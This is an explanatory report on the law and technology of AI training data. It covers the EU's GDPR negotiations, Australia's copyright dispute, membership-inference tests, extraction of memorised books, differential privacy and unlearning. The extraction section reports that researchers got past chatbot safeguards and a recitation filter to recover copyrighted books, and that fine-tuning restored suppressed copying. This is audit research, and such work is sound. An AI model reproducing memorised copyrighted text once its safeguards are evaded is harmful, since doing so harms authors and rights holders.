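The Council's text is only its opening position for talks with the European Parliament and the Commission. Those talks can't begin until Parliament settles its own position, which it expected to do in February 2027. The part of the Omnibus that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but it does not change the GDPR.

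The two members leading Parliament's work disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members, according to Ströbele Romero.

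Until the institutions agree on a text, a developer that wants to train on the portrait has to pass the existing three-step test, and the friend has only the existing right to object.

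## Australia's dispute over copyright and AI training, 2025 to 2026

The Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. Less than a year later, leaked documents showed that it was consulting on ways to let developers train on Australian works unless the owners opted out. The government has not published a draft law, so existing copyright law still applies.

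### Why training in Australia needs a licence

Australia's Copyright Act 1968 permits "fair dealing" only for listed purposes, whereas American judges can treat almost any kind of copying as fair use if the four factors favour it. Southern Cross University lists the Australian purposes as research and study, news reporting, criticism and review, satire and parody, and legal advice. A developer that described training as research would have trouble showing that copying billions of whole works for a commercial product was fair. Australia also has no text and data mining (TDM) exception, so a developer that copies works for training in Australia generally needs a licence from the owners.

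Proposals to change this predate generative AI. In 2014 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that copyright law allow for data mining, preferably through a fair use exception, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*. Parliament did not make the change.

The Act governs copying done in Australia. If a developer downloads the photographer's portrait to a server in Oregon and trains its model there, American law applies to that copying, even if she lives in Melbourne and the developer later sells the model to Australians. She might have a claim in Australia if the developer stored the weights on a local server and a court accepted that they contained her picture, as the Munich court accepted for song lyrics. Otherwise she would probably have to sue abroad. In November 2024 a Senate committee criticised offshore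 developers for "unprecedented theft", as quoted by the Copyright Agency (2024), which represents authors, publishers and visual artists.

### The proposed exception and the refusal

In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission asked for views on three options. The government could leave the law unchanged, make licensing easier (for instance through collecting societies, which license works and collect fees for many owners), or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. The Commission then received 728 submissions, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*, and creative industry bodies strongly opposed the exception. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) proposed a code of conduct instead.

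The government rejected the text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told parliament the next day that the exception would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* (2025). The government asked its Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum for creators, technology companies and others, to consider three other matters. Mallesons' *Creators first* lists them as a possible paid collective licensing scheme, the copyright status of AI-generated material, and a cheaper forum for small claims. In April 2026 the government repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception.

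### Data centres in exchange for a change in the law

Developers kept pressing for a copyright exception. According to So's *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (2026), they offered to pay into a fund for creators every year and to invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had visited in March and April, when the company was looking to make Australia its second base for training Claude. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) put the investment at stake for the government at $21.6bn.

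Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that the offer divided the governing Labor Party. Rowland insisted that the government would not give way on copyright, while the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, had the job of attracting AI infrastructure.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to settle the matter in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He said no company should train AI on Australian works without the artist's control, including "control of the price and value of their work". He called anything less theft, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). The recording industry association understood this to mean ordinary commercial licensing, in which each artist decides who may use a work and at what price.

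### The leaked proposals

On 15 September 2026 an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options in it:

- **Enough deals:** once an AI company had made financial deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any Australian material whose owner had not protected it.
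- **Collective deals:** AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations. These could license the work of everyone in their industry, including people who had never joined.

Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it. Pocock said this "flips the protection on copyright", because developers currently need permission unless an exception applies. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called it a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on".

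The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. The document lists both as principles, but the options are hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise. Copyright owners could refuse to take part, but those who took part would not set the price.

### Who would decide and who would pay

Other versions were under discussion. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industry groups, wrote to Albanese on 2 November about statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. An October letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026) objected to a "safe harbor", or protection from copyright claims, for developers that pay into a fund or reach a set number of deals. No draft law settles the details, so the table shows how each arrangement would probably work.

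| Arrangement | Who allows the training | Who sets the price | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing (current law) | Each copyright owner | The owner and the developer | Owners who make a deal |
| Compulsory licence | Parliament, and owners can't refuse | Negotiators, or a tribunal if they fail | Owners of the works covered |
| Extended collective licence | A collecting society, unless an owner opts out | The society and the developer | Members, and other owners the society can identify |
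| Safe harbour for deals | Parliament, once the developer has enough deals | The developer and the owners it deals with | Those owners |
| Safe harbour for fund payments | Parliament, once the developer pays | The government and developers | Whoever qualifies under the fund's rules |

Australia already has a compulsory licence that lets schools copy works without asking each owner, as long as they pay. A licence for AI training would be harder to price because a developer can't easily say how much one novel or photograph contributed to a model, whereas a school copies a chapter for a known class.

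A collective licence would be simpler for developers because they could negotiate with a few societies instead of millions of owners. It would also give creators more bargaining power than the fund, since a society could hold out for a better price. The effect of the safe harbour for deals would depend largely on what counted as "enough". If a company needed only a handful of agreements, it could pay the largest publishers and record labels and use everyone else's work without paying.

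### Copyright Plus

In *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI*, Kathy Bowrey, a law professor at UNSW in Sydney, starts from a different problem: artists often don't own the copyright in their work. A singer's record company, for example, may own her recordings and receive the fee when an AI company licenses them. Bowrey points out that Australia has no legislation protecting a person's image, voice or likeness comparable to laws elsewhere. If the record company has licensed the recordings, an AI remix probably won't infringe the singer's moral rights (her personal rights to be credited and to object to harmful changes to her work) either.

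Bowrey accepts that developers should license work from copyright owners, but argues that artists need protection beyond copyright. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents the framework as a way to do this "without turning back the clock on AI". The owner would still sell the licence and the artist would gain some separate protection, so the framework could in principle be combined with any arrangement in the table. It would also complicate licensing, because a developer might have to satisfy both the record company and the singer.

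### The developers' case

Developers say they need legal certainty before they can train models in Australia. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training until Australia deals with the copyright barriers. Independent MP Sophie Scamps told parliament about an industry claim that nobody could train a model in Australia while making deals with rights holders (*Adjournment debate on AI and the future of the arts*). She repeated the recording industry association's reply that this was nonsense, since AI companies already sign such deals elsewhere.

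Both sides have a point. A developer can license a record label's catalogue because the label controls the rights. It can't do that for the open web, where millions of people own a few pictures or posts each and many of those owners can't be traced. It could train only on licensed catalogues, but its model might be worse than that of a competitor that scraped the web in the United States.

Developers can also argue that the current law gives creators very little, because they can train models abroad on Australian works and then sell those models in Australia. Refusing an exception therefore keeps out the data centres but not the models, while a fund would at least pay creators something. Much of what a model learns from a song or a novel is also a pattern or style, which copyright doesn't protect, as Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* explains. This point helps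 defend the finished model, but training still involves copying the whole work.

The offer of investment is a weaker reason to change the law than it seems, because data centres can run models as well as train them. OpenAI made a deal with the Australian company NextDC in 2025, and Anthropic has agreed to lease part of a planned $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland. According to Information Age, Anthropic will probably use it only to run Claude unless the law changes. Australia may therefore lose training facilities if it keeps its law, but it won't lose all of the investment.

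### The creators' case

Creators object most strongly to losing the right to refuse the use of their work for AI training. IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), a July letter from publishers, broadcasters and music bodies, says that some owners would refuse at any price, for example to protect their reputation or culturally significant First Nations material. The signatories also fear that a proposed "AI Training Permit" would excuse past infringements and disadvantage companies that had paid for licences.

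They see no market failure that would justify such a scheme, since licensing deals are becoming more common around the world. In Australia, however, APRA AMCOS, which licenses music, says that no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in four years. It blames the companies, and its chief executive, Dean Ormston, told them to say what they need "and we'll negotiate a price". But companies that can train in the United States without paying have little reason to seek a licence in Australia. A new licensing scheme limited to training in Australia wouldn't change that unless it was cheap or convenient enough for them to train there.

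Creators also doubt that opting out would protect them. In their October letter, they call registries burdensome and robots.txt unworkable, and robots.txt does have serious gaps. Their claim that the proposals would put Australia out of step with the United States is less convincing, because Judges Alsup and Chhabria both treated training on books as fair use, which requires no payment. The EU's opt-out exception requires none either, so an opt-out scheme with payment could leave Australian copyright owners better off than European ones.

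Whether the proposals would breach international treaties depends on their design. The creators argue in their letters that the proposals would fail the three-step test for copyright exceptions, but the EU's Advocate General Szpunar concluded in November that model training could pass it, at least under an exception with an opt-out. The creators' objection to a fund that pays only Australians is stronger. Copyright treaties generally require a country to treat foreign authors no worse than its own, and developers train models on works from all over the world. Paying foreign owners too would answer the objection, but each Australian would then receive less.

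### After the leak

APRA AMCOS started a campaign called "Not theirs to take" in November 2026, with support from the Australian Society of Authors, *The Guardian* and others. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) notes the tension between such a case, which would rest on companies having needed consent, and a payment scheme, which assumes that they can train on the work if they pay. Much of the copying also happened overseas, which the claimants would have to address.

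Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on 24 November. In Recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It also wants more transparency about training data. The committee did not say how the payments would work. According to Bansal, it wanted to strengthen copyright while still attracting AI investment to Australia.

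The opposition Coalition backed a new way to compensate artists, but the music industry still opposed any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work and made clear that it prefers licensing. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which is still consulting and expects to release draft legislation in early 2027.

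### What the options would mean for the portrait

If the photographer lives in Australia and a developer wants to copy her portrait there to train an image model, she can currently refuse or name a price. If the developer copies it in the United States, she can sue there without registering it first, because it is a foreign work. But the limits on statutory damages still apply, so the case may not be worth bringing.

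Under a compulsory licence, the photographer would lose the right to refuse but would be paid, probably very little. If developers paid A$100 million for a billion pictures, each picture would earn ten cents before administrative costs. An extended collective licence would let a society such as the Copyright Agency license her portrait even if she had never heard of the society, and she might have to claim her share. Bell (2026), a lawyer in Melbourne, questions whether smaller creators would have meaningful bargaining power alongside larger owners. A safe harbour for deals would give the photographer no bargaining power, because the developer could meet its target without her.

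The photographer could still opt out under either leaked option. If a line in robots.txt counted as digital protection, opting out would take her a few minutes. If she had to put her gallery behind a login, she would hide it from potential clients. Recommendation 31 refers to large language models, so read literally, it would not help a photographer whose work trains an image generator, though the government could write a broader law.

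None of these arrangements would pay the friend in the portrait or let her refuse, so she would still depend on the Privacy Act. If the model started producing new pictures of her, she might benefit more from the protection against AI-generated likenesses that the committee separately called for, or from the kind of laws Bowrey has in mind.

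## Proving that data was used and removing it from a model

To enforce a right over training data, someone usually has to show that a developer used the data, and the developer then has to be able to remove it from the model. The photographer can't claim a fee for a portrait if nobody can show that the model was trained on it. A deletion request does the friend little good if the developer can't remove her face from the weights. A court or regulator can make a developer hand over its records, which may show whether it used the data. Without those records, people outside the company have to test the model itself.

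### Testing a model for a single document

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training set. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training on a document tends to raise the probabilities of that document's words. The tester therefore measures the probability the model assigns to the text. Predictable text also scores highly, so better tests compare the score with that of a reference model not trained on the document.

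Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tried to prove that particular documents were used in training, under unusually good conditions. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, a coin flip decided which one went into the training data. They used the institute's own version of the model, trained on the same data apart from the swapped documents, as the reference.

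For documents that appeared once in the training data, training raised the probability of the included document more than that of its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs, so a single exposure usually has a measurable effect. But when the researchers set the test to flag only 1 per cent of the documents outside the training set, it identified just 3.8 per cent of those inside.

That 1 per cent is the false-positive rate, and it matters a great deal in court. Suppose a publisher runs the same test on 100,000 articles, of which 200 were in the training data:

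| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 200 | 99,800 |
| Articles the test flags | about 8 | 998 |

Only about 8 of the 1,006 flagged articles, or 0.8 per cent, were in the training data. If half of the articles had been in it, 79 per cent of the flags would be right, but the publisher doesn't know the share beforehand. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends judging tests by how much they catch at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1 per cent, rather than by average accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test on OLMo caught 0.19 per cent of the included documents.

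### Why many early tests were flawed

Many earlier tests seemed to work much better, but researchers often compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it, and the two groups differed in topic and style. A program could tell the groups apart without using the model, and Banaei and colleagues cite work in which such programs beat the best published tests. In their own experiments with matched documents, tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

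Stronger methods are only somewhat better at detecting whether a document was used in training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many reference models, to models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the chance that the attack ranked a training document above one not used in training stayed below 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

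Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, have a more basic objection. A claimant must show that the test would rarely flag the document if the developer had not trained on it. To measure that, the claimant would need to know what else was in the training set or retrain the model without the document, and outsiders can do neither for a large commercial model. (Banaei and colleagues could do it because the Allen Institute publishes its data and training order.)

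A developer could also challenge the test by running it on similar items. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a courtroom scenario in which an auditor accuses a company of using sensitive data, and the company replies that the test also flags very similar items it never used. For the portrait, these might be other pictures from the same session.

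### Testing a collection and planting marked text

Evidence adds up across documents. With the OLMo reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the training, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model, which an outsider could get more easily.

The comparison documents must be of the same kind as the suspected ones. Banaei and colleagues compared posts from a question-and-answer website with 13 scientific papers that weren't in the model's training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The model had been trained on other scientific papers, so it assigned a higher probability to all such papers. A photographer with one portrait can't provide a fair comparison, though a publisher with similar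 unpublished articles might be able to.

A single document is easier to detect when it is used repeatedly in training. The test detected 6 per cent of the scientific papers used once and 79 per cent of those used eight times, though the second figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three sounder kinds of proof: planted "canaries", watermarked data and extraction. A canary is text that an owner adds to her data to recognise later. The photographer could generate 1,000 random sentences, publish one of them, picked at random, on her website, and keep the other 999 secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others, so she knows the false-positive rate without having to retrain anything. A watermark works in the same way but uses a pattern spread through the data.

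She has to add the canary to her page's text before the crawler copies the page, and a filter may remove it as an odd sentence. If it appears only once, it may leave too faint a trace to detect. A canary in the text is also only indirect evidence about the portrait, because the developer may have kept the text and discarded the picture.

### How much of a book models can reproduce

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training data. If the reproduced passage is long and distinctive enough, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

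Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, or about 37 words, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5 per cent of the time. As a check, they ran the procedure on books published after the models' training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

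Cooper and colleagues found that most of the models they compared had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from the first few words. Every model had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because each copyright owner would need evidence about their own book.

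Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of copying. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards to start? | Cost of the continuation requests |
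|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show how much the model had memorised, because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

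A third experiment is more disputed. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial models to turn plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. They reported that the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure because it includes matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts for each excerpt. The accepted minimum is about 37 words, and the summaries may also have contained some of the books' original wording. Cooper wrote the critique after people involved in current or possible lawsuits asked about using the study as evidence.

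The criticism of the headline figure is convincing. In the tests on authors whose books the models had not been fine-tuned on, 76.6 per cent of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in matches of 50 or more. Cooper also says that the study lacks the controls needed to estimate false positives. Liu and colleagues describe two controls using unrelated books, but these would not necessarily reveal leaks from the summaries. But some results don't depend on short matches. For *Coraline*, passages of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of the book, and Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction.

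A result like that would help an author in Germany, where the Munich court in *GEMA v OpenAI* inferred from a model's outputs that its weights contained copies. But failing to extract a work doesn't prove that the developer never used it.

### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit what a model learns from any one example in the first place. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one example changes the result of training only slightly:

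$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

- $M$ is the training procedure, which includes some randomness.
- $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one example, such as the portrait. The inequality must hold whichever of them contains it.
- $S$ is any set of models that training might produce.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the example can change the probabilities. A smaller value means stronger privacy.
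- $\delta$ is a very small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

If $\varepsilon$ is 2, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so a result with a one-in-a-million chance without the portrait could have a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million with it. The formula also limits membership tests, so a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate could identify at most about 7.4 per cent of the examples. The test on OLMo identified fewer than that without any differential privacy, but the formula's limit applies to every example, however unusual, and to attacks that nobody has invented yet. At $\varepsilon=8$ the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the formula alone guarantees very little.

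To get the guarantee, the training software caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise to every update. Google did this for the whole training of VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with an ordinary Google model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 |
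| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 |

Google's team says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. But the team found no memorisation in a test on about a million training samples.

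The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages therefore gets much weaker protection than the value of 2 suggests.

Adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning is easier, but it leaves the original training data unprotected and still lowers quality. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy on AG, a text classification test, fell from 90.1 to 75.3 per cent at $\varepsilon=3$. Weakening the privacy guarantee to $\varepsilon=8$ raised accuracy only to 77.1 per cent.

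Models trained with differential privacy may also make more things up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI topics and had it write about those topics. On average, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6 per cent at $\varepsilon=8$. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9 per cent. This could be awkward for a developer in Europe, since the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

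### Removing data after training

Exact unlearning produces a model that the deleted data has not influenced at all. The simplest way to do this is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

Splitting the data into parts, called shards, can reduce the computation needed for retraining. Suppose a developer makes 20 shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the friend asks for deletion, the developer removes the portrait from its shard and retrains only that model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But a hundred requests spread at random would affect nearly every shard. Each model also learns from much less data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* adds that such methods require a special training process from the start, so they can't help with a large model already trained in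 the usual way.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the model behaves more like one retrained without the data. For instance, a developer might train an image model to do worse on the portrait while keeping its performance on other pictures. *Erase at the Core* (2026) proposes changing weights throughout the network, because changing only the output layer can leave information in earlier layers. Some methods have mathematical guarantees, but most of the theory covers much simpler models than today's generators. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood".

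Output filters are cheap and quick to install, but they do not protect models whose weights people can download, and they are not fully reliable even on commercial services. Gemini's recitation filter sometimes stopped Ahmed and colleagues, but they found ways to continue.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking a model about the material meant to be removed. A good score may mean that the information is gone, or only that the model no longer gives it when asked those questions.

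Fine-tuning can bring suppressed text back. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both as a basic text predictor and as a chat model trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues found that the basic version readily reproduced books and the chat version hardly did, but that fine-tuning the chat version on Haruki Murakami's novels restored most of the copying. This comparison may have the same weakness as their five-word matches. In an earlier experiment that Cooper describes, which met the stricter standard, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface until it reproduced passages from *New York Times* articles. The developers had trained these models to behave as assistants, not to unlearn particular texts, so the results are stronger evidence against relying on refusals and filters than against unlearning.

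Users can also put removed information back through their prompts. If a user tells a model the age of someone whose data was removed and where they live, even a perfectly retrained model may guess something about their health from what it learned about similar people.

### Whether unlearning and legal deletion have the same aim

Removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different aims, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of him. Many unlearning papers assume that the GDPR's right to erasure extends to trained models, but lawyers still debate whether it does.

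*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that the law requires less than full removal. If a company anonymises someone's data, the data is no longer personal and the right to be forgotten is satisfied. This works better for a table of customer records than for a portrait, which is hard to anonymise without hiding the face. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the company would still have to show that the chance of extracting the person's data from a model is insignificant. Some researchers similarly argue that a model trained with differential privacy already protects people and has nothing to unlearn.

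Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful. They agree that current methods often fall short of what laws such as the EU's AI Act might require, but they think researchers and policymakers can close many of the gaps together.

Honouring every deletion request exactly could also expose the data of people who never made one. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, even perfect retraining without the deleted data lets an attacker who controls a few people's data reconstruct nearly all the rest.

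The objection about different aims matters most when someone complains about a model's output. If the friend objects to her portrait being used without permission, retraining the model without it solves the problem, even if the model later draws a similar face by chance. But if she objects to the model drawing pictures of her, a filter may help more.

### Which method meets which legal demand

The table is for cases in which the relevant law covers the data and the developer also deletes its stored copies where that law requires it.

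| Legal demand | Retraining without the data | Approximate unlearning | Output filter | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR erasure | Satisfies it | May satisfy it | May satisfy it if retraining would be disproportionate | May make changes to the model unnecessary if the model is anonymous |
| GDPR objection | Satisfies it if later models leave the data out too | May satisfy it for the existing model | May satisfy it for the existing model, but not for later training | Does not satisfy it |
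| CCPA deletion | Satisfies it | May satisfy it | May satisfy it | May satisfy it if the system can't output the data |
| Model deletion order | Satisfies it only if the developer destroys the old model | Does not satisfy it | Does not satisfy it | Does not satisfy it |
| Finding that a model is anonymous | Not enough alone | Not enough alone | May help if users can't get the weights | May satisfy it, with tests as further evidence |

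Differential privacy doesn't resolve a person's objection to the use of their portrait, because a developer that adds noise during training still uses the portrait. It is more useful for showing that a model is anonymous. Anonymity has to hold for everyone in the training data, so removing one person who complained isn't enough to establish it. Even with differential privacy, a regulator would have to check the value of $\varepsilon$ and how often the same person's data appeared.

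For the CCPA, it is still up to California's regulators whether a filter is enough under AB 1008.

A model deletion order is the least flexible demand. A company under an order like Everalbum's couldn't comply by unlearning, because it would still have a product built from its users' photographs. To replace the model, it would have to train a new one on data it was allowed to use.
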